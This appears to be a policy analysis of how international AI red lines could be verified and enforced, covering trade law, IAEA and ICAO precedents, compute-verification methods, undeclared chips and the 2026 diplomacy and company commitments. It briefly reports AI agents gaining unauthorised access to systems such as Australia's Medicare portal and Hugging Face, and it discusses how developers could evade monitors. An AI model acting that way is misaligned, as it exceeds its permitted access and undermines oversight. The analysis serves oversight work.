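The closest precedent is a United States ban on shrimp from countries that did not require fishing boats to protect sea turtles. American officials certified which countries did. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the ban's aim but ruled against the way the United States had applied it. American officials had expected other countries to adopt essentially the same rules as the United States, and had negotiated seriously with only some exporters. They had also turned away shrimp from boats that protected turtles if the boats came from an uncertified country. The United States won in 2001, after it had begun accepting comparably effective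 programmes and made more effort to negotiate.

An AI scheme could pass a similar test if its standards allowed for different kinds of law, its auditors treated all countries alike and it offered every country a real chance to join. It might also need a separate route for careful developers in uncertified countries, which the Beijing proposal lacks. The shrimp case concerned goods, whereas access to a model over the internet would probably count as a service. The rules on services have similar exceptions, but WTO judges have rarely applied them to anything like AI.

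Governments could also ask WTO members for a waiver. They got one in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, under which participants trade rough diamonds only with each other to keep out stones that finance wars. But waivers usually need consensus, so an excluded AI power could block one. A government might instead claim that the ban protects its national security. In 2019, a WTO panel decided that panels may review such claims, but the United States disagrees. A case over the ban might never get a final ruling, because the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019.

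Proving that the standards are about safety may be a bigger difficulty. Dong argues that terms such as "safety case" and "frontier threshold" have "quietly doubled as tools of industrial policy", shielding some firms and controlling who may enter the market. Chinese officials could make the same accusation about any audit based on American companies' practices. WTO rules forbid disguised restrictions on trade, so the accusation would matter legally as well as politically. The best defence would be to publish the criteria and use auditors from several rival countries.

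### Nuclear inspectors and aviation auditors

The IAEA has real powers, but they depend on the nature of nuclear material. A state without nuclear weapons that has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare its nuclear material and let inspectors measure it. The inspectors then do a kind of bookkeeping:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 15 kg, it should have 105 kg left. If inspectors find only 97 kg, 8 kg is missing, which is the amount the IAEA treats as possibly enough for one bomb. Inspectors can't track an AI model this way, because copying the file leaves the original in place.

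*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts nuclear sites, where inspectors can measure uranium enrichment, with data centres, where they would find no physical trace of whether a past computation was permitted or prohibited. They could count the chips, but that would show only what the data centre is able to compute.

The nuclear model has two further limits that the Global Call's organisers do not discuss. The treaty's five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States and China, don't have to accept full inspections and have volunteered only some of their sites. An AI agency that copied this arrangement could not require full inspections in the countries with most of the frontier developers. The IAEA also can't punish violations itself. Its board reports them to the UN Security Council, where the same five states have vetoes.

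The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), one of GovAI's models, is closer to the Beijing idea because it audits governments. Since 1999 its auditors have checked whether countries supervise their airlines properly, including whether they have enough trained inspectors and follow up on the faults they find. ICAO publishes serious concerns but can't ground aircraft. Countries with valuable markets decide how to respond. After an audit found major faults in Thailand's oversight in 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding new flights. The United States lowered Thailand's safety rating later that year after its own assessment.

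| | IAEA safeguards | ICAO audits | A body for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | Nuclear material and sites | National aviation authorities | National AI rules (Beijing), or AI systems themselves (Global Call FAQ) |
| Access | Treaty right, with wider access in states that accept an extra protocol | Agreed visits and documents | Not settled |
| After a failure | Report to the Security Council | Published concern, then restrictions by other states | Loss of market access (Beijing) |
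| What makes it work | Material that inspectors can measure | Detailed standards and decades of accident records | Neither exists yet |

Aviation auditors can check a country against a long list of standards that nearly every government has accepted. AI auditors would have no such list, since even the testing institutes have not agreed on what counts as a passing result. Airlines also have a strong interest in their country passing, because they need to land in other countries, while a frontier developer in a large country can make a great deal of money from its domestic market alone.

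Aviation is still the better model to start from, because an AI body could audit whether a regulator has staff, legal powers and a record of using them without first solving the problem of inspecting computation. Such audits would reveal a country that has a strict law but no staff to enforce it, though they would not detect a secret government project.

### Three ways to check a claim

Inspectors need evidence about the computers themselves to catch a secret project or a company that lies to its regulator. The IDAIS-Venice statement names three sources: independent audits, software such as audit trails, and mechanisms on AI chips. It calls for using these methods first to confirm a developer's test results and check that the safeguards in its safety case are in place. States might later use them to check each other's declarations of large training runs.

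*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware-related methods on a scale from deployable today to speculative. The methods that would be most useful for a treaty tended to be the least mature.

#### Independent audits

Ansari thinks on-site inspection could be used now, because it needs no new technology. Inspectors can count chips, compare serial numbers with a register, read records and interview staff. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also suggests that methods based on people may be the most readily available, since a whistleblower needs no special equipment. But visits are expensive, and inspectors cannot see what happens between them. The strictest kind of audit, with short-notice visits and destructive tests on sample chips, is not yet practical.

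#### Software audit trails

The simplest audit trail is a log in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before. If somebody changes an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. An outsider who holds the latest fingerprint can therefore check whether anybody has rewritten the log, but cannot tell from the fingerprints whether the developer logged everything or whether the entries were true.

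Inspectors could test the entries by repeating some of the work. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training and record the data used in between. Inspectors would pick some intervals at random, run them again on a computer that both sides trust, and compare the results. By the arithmetic behind the rule of three, if 1% of the intervals are false, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. If the run had 10,000 intervals, the inspectors would repeat only 3% of it. For a run that cost $100 million, that is about $3 million of computing, which a treaty body could afford. Nobody has yet developed a version of this that is both efficient and provably secure, so Ansari puts it among the methods that still need research. The method also checks only the runs that a developer has declared.

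Dong is more optimistic and writes that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. Such proofs exist, but Ansari reports that they take too much computation to cover a large training run. They might be useful sooner for smaller claims, such as which version of a model a company tested.

#### Mechanisms on chips

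The most ambitious idea is a meter inside each chip that counts its calculations. A regulator could then check whether a developer had crossed a compute threshold without relying on the developer's figures. Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters, but they were designed to find faults, and the chip's owner can access them through its basic software. No one has built a working prototype of a tamper-resistant version. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take four more years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the firms had started in April 2026, when Ansari published the ratings, the meters would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034.

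Some chips can also run a program in a sealed area and sign a report of what ran there. The owner cannot see inside, so a developer could show, without handing over the model, that it had run a particular safety test. In the systems Ansari reviewed, this worked for one chip at a time, but a frontier training run uses thousands.

Checking a chip's location is easier. A trusted server sends the chip a puzzle and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 km away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly cannot be in Beijing. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. Location checks would help expose smuggling, but they do not reveal what a chip is computing.

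#### Devices outside the chip

Some researchers want to attach equipment to existing data centres instead of waiting for new chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device, still at the schematic stage, that would record the data entering and leaving a group of computers so that both sides could check it later.

Electricity use is another possible source of evidence. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured the current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip while it trained models, answered requests and did work unrelated to AI. In some recordings, training was hidden inside work declared as answering requests, as a cheating developer might do. These measurements of a single chip are an early step towards monitoring a data centre with 50,000 chips.

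Earlier classifiers, which used signals such as power and network traffic, identified AI training with 95% accuracy when nobody was trying to fool them. Suppose 20 out of 10,000 large computing jobs break the rules. Even if a classifier is right 95% of the time about both violations and innocent jobs, it will catch 19 violations but also flag 499 innocent jobs. Inspectors would need a second check, such as repeating part of each flagged job, to find the real violations.

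| Method | What it could establish | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Which chips are present and what the records show | Deployable now |
| Classifying computing jobs | Whether chips are probably training a model | Deployable with cooperative operators, near-term against cheats |
| Timing a chip's replies | Roughly where it is | Near-term |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Whether the declared run took place as described | Needs research |
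| Signed reports from sealed areas | Which program ran | Needs research |
| Meters on chips | How much calculation took place | Needs research |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sounds more hopeful than Ansari. It concludes that verifying many agreements is likely feasible, even if governments need to do so very soon, given substantial political will and some participation from the inspected countries. The two assessments are compatible, because governments with enough political will could station inspectors in each other's data centres right away. They don't yet have a way to get the same assurance without admitting a rival's experts, so a treaty signed soon would need far more intrusive inspections than one signed in the 2030s.

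Ansari argues that chip mechanisms should work like the IAEA's arrangements, under which a state that interferes with a check leaves evidence behind. The mechanisms don't have to be unbreakable. A government with a good laboratory could probably defeat the protection on one chip, but doing it thousands of times would be very expensive. Planting a weakness at the factory would work better, so China might distrust a meter designed in the United States, and the United States might distrust one designed in China, however well it worked.

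### The computers nobody declared

Apart from some visits, all these checks apply only to data centres that inspectors already know about. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: monitoring known chips, tracking new ones as they leave the factory, and finding hidden ones. The eight proposals for international agreements that they compared concentrate on the first task. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, as developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer chips.

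The researchers cite figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Epoch had located the data centres that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it was looking only for large data centres. It had traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. Of the rest, hundreds of thousands and possibly millions have no known owner. Most of these are probably in ordinary commercial use, but an inspector couldn't tell which.

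Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, largely because of their cooling equipment. Below that size they may miss them. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a realistic rate for training, then 10,000 of them running for 30 days perform

10⁴ × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (2.6 × 10⁶) ≈ 10²⁵ operations

A hidden site at the limit of reliable satellite detection could therefore reach the European Union's threshold in a month and the higher threshold in California and New York in ten months. It would need about one in 2,000 of the world's frontier AI chips.

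Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore concludes that, for rules on what people may do with models, checking computing jobs gives high confidence only if inspectors monitor virtually all the relevant groups of chips. The Beijing red lines on cyberattacks and self-copying concern what a finished model does, so they would be much harder to verify this way than a ban on very large training runs.

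Tracking new chips is the most promising of the three tasks because so few factories make them. If governments started now, they could track almost every new advanced chip from the factory to a registered building, and the hidden stock would gradually become obsolete. They would still need cooperation from Taiwan, the United States and eventually China, which is trying to build its own advanced chip industry.

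### The institutes' network and its possible rivals

The Global Call's organisers describe the international network of AI safety institutes as "well-positioned" to help with verification. Its members have much of the necessary expertise, but their founding agreement gives them no authority to inspect anything.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) describes the network as a forum of technical organisations. The ten founding members plan to share research, work towards common testing methods, help each other interpret results and include countries at every level of development. The statement qualifies each plan with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". It gives members no right to enter laboratories or demand documents, and it sets no penalties.

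The network could still do part of this work. Its members already run tests together, so they could write the audit procedures that the FAQ asks for and train the auditors. Governments would have to sign a treaty giving the auditors access and fund their work. They would also have to bring China, which is not a member, into the network, or at least get it to accept the audit results. If the auditors judged national laws, as the Beijing signatories wanted, each institute would have to stay out of the audit of its own country, since its government pays its staff.

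In July 2025 China proposed a different organisation, a global body for AI cooperation with a provisional headquarters in Shanghai. According to Concordia AI, its three announced aims are to cooperate on innovation, close the gap between rich and poor countries in AI, and coordinate governance better. A year later, the chair's statement at the World AI Conference backed an agreement to establish it as the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026). The aims do not include inspections, and the United States, which rejects international control of AI, would be unlikely to admit inspectors from a body based in Shanghai.

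## What governments and companies had taken up by late 2026

On 24 November 2026, five weeks before the Global Call's deadline, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Governments were therefore probably not close to finishing one. As far as public reports show, the year's main diplomatic meetings had produced no agreement on red lines that included a way to enforce them. Governments and companies took up some of the accompanying measures, but mostly as promises they can withdraw.

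A government adopts a measure when it commits itself to carrying it out. A text can resemble the scientists' proposals only because its drafters had the same worries, and many speakers mention red lines without committing anyone to anything, so it is easy to overstate how much governments and companies took up. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for agreed international red lines in a speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). He also wanted independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). His position is very close to what the Global Call's organisers want, but he has no power to bind a state.

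### The campaign's timetable

The organisers had planned their route to an agreement around meetings that were already in the diplomatic calendar.

| What the organisers hoped for | What followed |
|---|---|
| Governments endorse a first set of red lines in Delhi in February | A voluntary declaration, mostly about spreading the benefits of AI |
| The UN's scientific panel publishes a brief on verifiable red lines | A report in June that warns of catastrophic harm |
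| The Geneva Dialogue publishes a fuller set in July | A first round of discussions, with the next due in May 2027 |
| Ministers or the General Assembly open the way to treaty talks by the end of the year | Speeches in September and Guterres's request in November |

The campaign's account suggests that it got little from the Delhi summit. The FAQ for *Global Call for AI Red Lines* describes at length what has happened since the launch, including contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries and a workshop held during the summit. It mentions no endorsement of red lines by the governments there, and the organisers would surely have reported one.

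The scientific panel has 40 members, and Yoshua Bengio is a co-chair. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the panel's warning that the evidence governments need may arrive too late for them to use. This supports the IDAIS position that doubt should count against the developer. But governments can't write a prohibition from a general warning, and the organisers had wanted the panel to say which red lines are clear enough to verify.

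At the Geneva Dialogue, Guterres called for worldwide controls that put safety first, especially for children. dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI* reports that the second session will be in New York in May 2027. Any red lines that governments define there will therefore miss the campaign's deadline by at least four months. In the same week, the UN launched a commission of more than 40 heads of state, officials and company executives to widen access to AI and build trust. Stokel-Walker describes its mandate as practical rather than regulatory. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, admitted at the event that agreement among 193 countries is "almost impossible".

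At the World AI Conference in Shanghai later in July, Guterres asked governments to adopt common approaches to testing and risk management. He also said that nobody should put an AI system in a child's hands "before it has been proven safe", according to UN News' *Guterres*. This is stricter than the Global Call's FAQ, which asks for an assessment of child-facing systems but doesn't say that developers have to prove safety. China's main contribution at the conference was the chair's statement backing a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which resembles the international body that IDAIS proposed, but its announced aims don't include enforcement.

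At the General Assembly in September, Guterres proposed a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework with independent oversight. French President Macron said countries must build the capacity to audit AI models rather than depend on a few private companies, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Both proposals are accompanying measures that don't require a list of red lines.

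One of the most detailed requests that week came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who asked the Security Council for agreements that ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common standards for testing models, better verification and an international system for reporting serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). These requests closely resemble those in the IDAIS statements. The British foreign secretary promised to put AI at the centre of his country's G20 presidency in 2027, which is also after the Global Call's deadline.

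France, which holds the G7 presidency until 31 December, named AI safety as a priority. Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris declaration of 9 November, which is the closest thing to the "coalition of the willing" that the organisers had in mind. A regulator could build on its commitments to outside evaluation, but the declaration doesn't establish an international prohibition.

The Chemical Weapons Convention may offer a quicker route for one of the red lines, because nearly every country already belongs to it and its members could agree on how it applies to AI without first negotiating a new treaty. According to the FAQ, the organisation that enforces the convention began listing ways people could misuse AI for chemical weapons in a March 2026 report. Progress on autonomous weapons has been slower, even though that red line has the longest diplomatic history. Guterres had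 wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, but the November conference only extended the talks.

The campaign has set two targets, and whether it has failed depends on which is used. The signed text calls for an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026, and none of these texts comes close to that. The FAQ sets a lower target, a resolution or ministerial statement that leads to negotiations. Governments could in principle still meet it, because the General Assembly adopts many of its resolutions in December.

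### What Washington and Beijing agreed

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two countries held the first AI dialogue of their current series shortly before President Xi's visit to Washington in September. At the end of the visit, they announced further talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a passage from each government. Neither passage contains a prohibition, and the two are almost identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where the Chinese State Council writes "AI".

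The US-China incident channel is the closest match to a request in the IDAIS statements, since the Venice signatories wanted countries to report incidents and plan for emergencies together. But the White House announced it without a starting date, and the two governments had not said which incidents it would cover or what information they would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

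Experts disagree about what the planned US-China AI incident channel should be for. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge suggests that one trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If a Chinese company's agent broke into an American hospital's server, read some settings and left everything working, Chinese officials would have to call Washington under Triolo's trigger but probably not under Chan's. The agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal did roughly this. The choice of trigger would therefore determine whether governments hear about such near misses or only about disasters.

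Triolo also points out that both countries would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, because a government can only pass on incidents it knows about. The channel would need technical staff who could judge a report quickly. All of this would be easier to set up than inspections of a rival's data centres, and the channel could still work when relations are bad, provided each side trusts the other with sensitive information.

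Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the new dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The day after the meeting, he announced something closer to a red line: the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

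The first part of that sentence covers every military decision, but the second covers only major actions and might allow a single drone to select its own target. "Involved" is also a low standard. An officer with thirty seconds to approve forty targets is involved in the decision but has no time to check them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, similarly warned VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

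VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, so nobody can settle these questions by reading it. China's account is more general. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asks both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons had no monitoring either, but both governments included it in their official summaries.

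Shenzhen is still some evidence for the Global Call organisers' view that rivals can agree on a prohibition before they agree on anything else. In September, Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejected global control of AI. In November, he spoke of "joint guardrails" with China and said that both presidents wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if these would destroy trillions of dollars of value. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) quotes both remarks. Trump seems more willing to deal with one powerful rival than to accept rules from an international body. If so, the campaign's best chance of involving the United States may be outside the UN.

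### The White House accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement with the White House, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls. The agreement carries no penalties and leaves enforcement to the companies, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026).

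The accord became more specific on 3 December, when the companies met officials to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the results:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It will also announce how it plans to put internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
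- By the same date, it "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review its compliance.

The accord sets a date for an audit, which the IDAIS scientists never did. It is also practical, since a company can hire an auditor in a month, but nobody is obliged to follow it. The published milestones also don't specify what the auditor may examine. A company could meet the deadline whether it gave its auditor access to the "staff, systems and records" that the Venice signatories wanted or only a folder of test results.

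The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This wording fits the break-ins by AI agents earlier in the year, and a company could use tripwires to comply. The accord therefore resembles parts of the Oxford and Venice statements. Reports on the accord do not credit the scientists, and recent events are enough to explain its contents.

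### What companies promised in Seoul and Beijing

The Global Call asked governments to build on companies' existing promises, especially the commitments from the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies signed these in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework with its thresholds for intolerable risk by February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below those thresholds.

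METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, found that twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. The Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly called Zhipu, was not among the twelve, although it had signed in Seoul and is also on the Global Call's list of supporting organisations.

Researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, graded the quality of the same twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 criteria, based on how dangerous industries manage risk, to assess how each company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and decides who is responsible. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

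The low scores partly reflect demanding criteria. The researchers also graded what companies had written, which may differ from what they do, so a careful company with a short policy would score badly. But nearly every framework failed to specify the capabilities at which the company would pause development, and that gap is hard to excuse. It is the most important finding in the document for anyone who hopes to turn the Seoul commitments into red lines.

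In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed a separate set of safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China, a state-backed trade body. They promised to maintain safety teams, try to provoke harmful behaviour from their models before release, be more open about them, protect data and infrastructure, and study the risks of advanced AI. The commitments overlap with those of the Western companies but don't include thresholds for intolerable risk, so a company could keep all of them without having a point at which it would stop.

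Outsiders also have a harder time checking whether the Chinese companies have kept their promises, because a safety team or a red-teaming exercise leaves less of a public record than a published framework. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers some of the same companies. Its expert panel grades developers on public information and survey answers, and in December 2025 it gave the three Chinese developers it assessed grades in the D range. Meta and xAI also got a D, so nationality explains little about the low grades. The index uses the institute's own standards, so it can't show how many of the seventeen companies had complied with the Chinese commitments.

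### Two thresholds under pressure

A voluntary threshold costs little until a company reaches it or a competitor gets close. Both happened in 2026.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the oldest of the company frameworks. In versions before 2026, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It replaced the policy with a new version on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

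There is a reasonable argument for the change. If Anthropic stopped alone while a less careful company carried on, that company would soon have the most capable models, and the world might be no safer. The Global Call's organisers use the same argument when they say that thresholds have to apply to everybody. But the new condition cancels the pledge in a close race, because no company then has a significant lead. That is when people would most want the pledge, since companies in a close race are under pressure to skip safety work.

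Anthropic kept a different red line at about the same time. According to the campaign's FAQ, Anthropic's $200 million contract with the US Department of War restricted the use of its AI for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the company refused to drop these restrictions. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then signed a letter urging their own companies to uphold the same limits. Refusing the department put one contract at risk, whereas pausing training could have lost Anthropic its place among the leading developers. Companies may therefore be able to keep some red lines on the use of AI by themselves, while limits on developing it probably need a law that also binds their competitors.

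The other case concerns a rule that the FAQ presents as a red line already in operation. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level for cyberattack ability. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Above that level, as quoted in the FAQ, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified "safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a critical standard".

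On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at that level, and two days later it began releasing it to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and OpenAI limited Astra's full abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios.

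OpenAI did not obviously break its rule, which requires a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI said it had strengthened them. But it decided by itself that Astra had reached the threshold, which safeguards were good enough, and when it had met them. Axios had also reported in August that the company would rewrite its safety rules after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. An outside regulator might have approved the same release on the same day, but then someone without a product to sell would have made the decision.

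Whether Astra crosses a red line also depends on wording that few signatories will have compared. The Beijing statement says that no system should be *able* to carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, so Astra would probably cross that line however well OpenAI guarded it. The FAQ's example prohibits the "uncontrolled release" of such systems, which a restricted release might satisfy. OpenAI's rule permits both development and release once safeguards exist, so it sets conditions for going ahead and lacks the absolute limit of a red line. The rule may well be sensible, since defenders can use a powerful model to repair software, as the London signatories pointed out. But it is poor evidence that companies already have working prohibitions.

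### A third of the research budget

The most precise demand in any of the statements seems to have had the least effect. In Oxford and again in Beijing, the scientists asked AI developers and government funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, an October 2023 paper by Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Russell and others, had already proposed the same share for safety and ethical use together.

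The Venice statement replaced the earlier figure of a third with "a significant fraction" and changed who would spend the money. The earlier demand was mostly about developers' own budgets. The Venice signatories wanted international funds for independent research into safety and verification, which would grow to that fraction of the world's spending on AI research. The official summary of the Shanghai statement gives no share. IDAIS has not explained why it dropped the number. Some signatories may have found it too high, or they may have realised that nobody could check it.

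Checking it would be difficult even with full access to a company's accounts. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on research, with $7 billion for computing and $3 billion for staff and everything else. Its safety team accounts for 10% of the $3 billion and uses 2% of the computing, which comes to $440 million. It also spends $1.5 billion on training its models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and $500 million on protecting them from theft.

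| What the company counts as safety | Amount | Share of the research budget |
|---|---|---|
| The safety team and its computing | $0.44 billion | 4.4% |
| The above, plus training models to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests | $1.94 billion | 19.4% |
| All of the above, plus protection from theft | $2.44 billion | 24.4% |

The same company can truthfully report 4% or 24%. The middle row is the hardest to judge because a model that follows instructions is safer and also sells better, so the company would have paid for most of that work anyway. The demanded third of the budget is $3.3 billion, more than the company spends on everything except computing, so hiring more safety researchers would not be enough unless it also gave them a large part of its chips.

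The available estimates measure something other than spending. The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University found that about 2% of AI research papers published between 2017 and 2022 dealt with safety. Paper counts are a poor proxy for spending, since companies keep much of their work secret and one large experiment can cost more than a hundred papers. The figure is also old, and the field has grown since. Still, safety's share of spending would have to be many times its share of papers to come anywhere near a third.

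A share of computing would be easier to audit than a share of the budget, because data centres log which team uses which chips. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that much and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. By then the company had dissolved the team. No outsider had the right to see OpenAI's logs of chip use.
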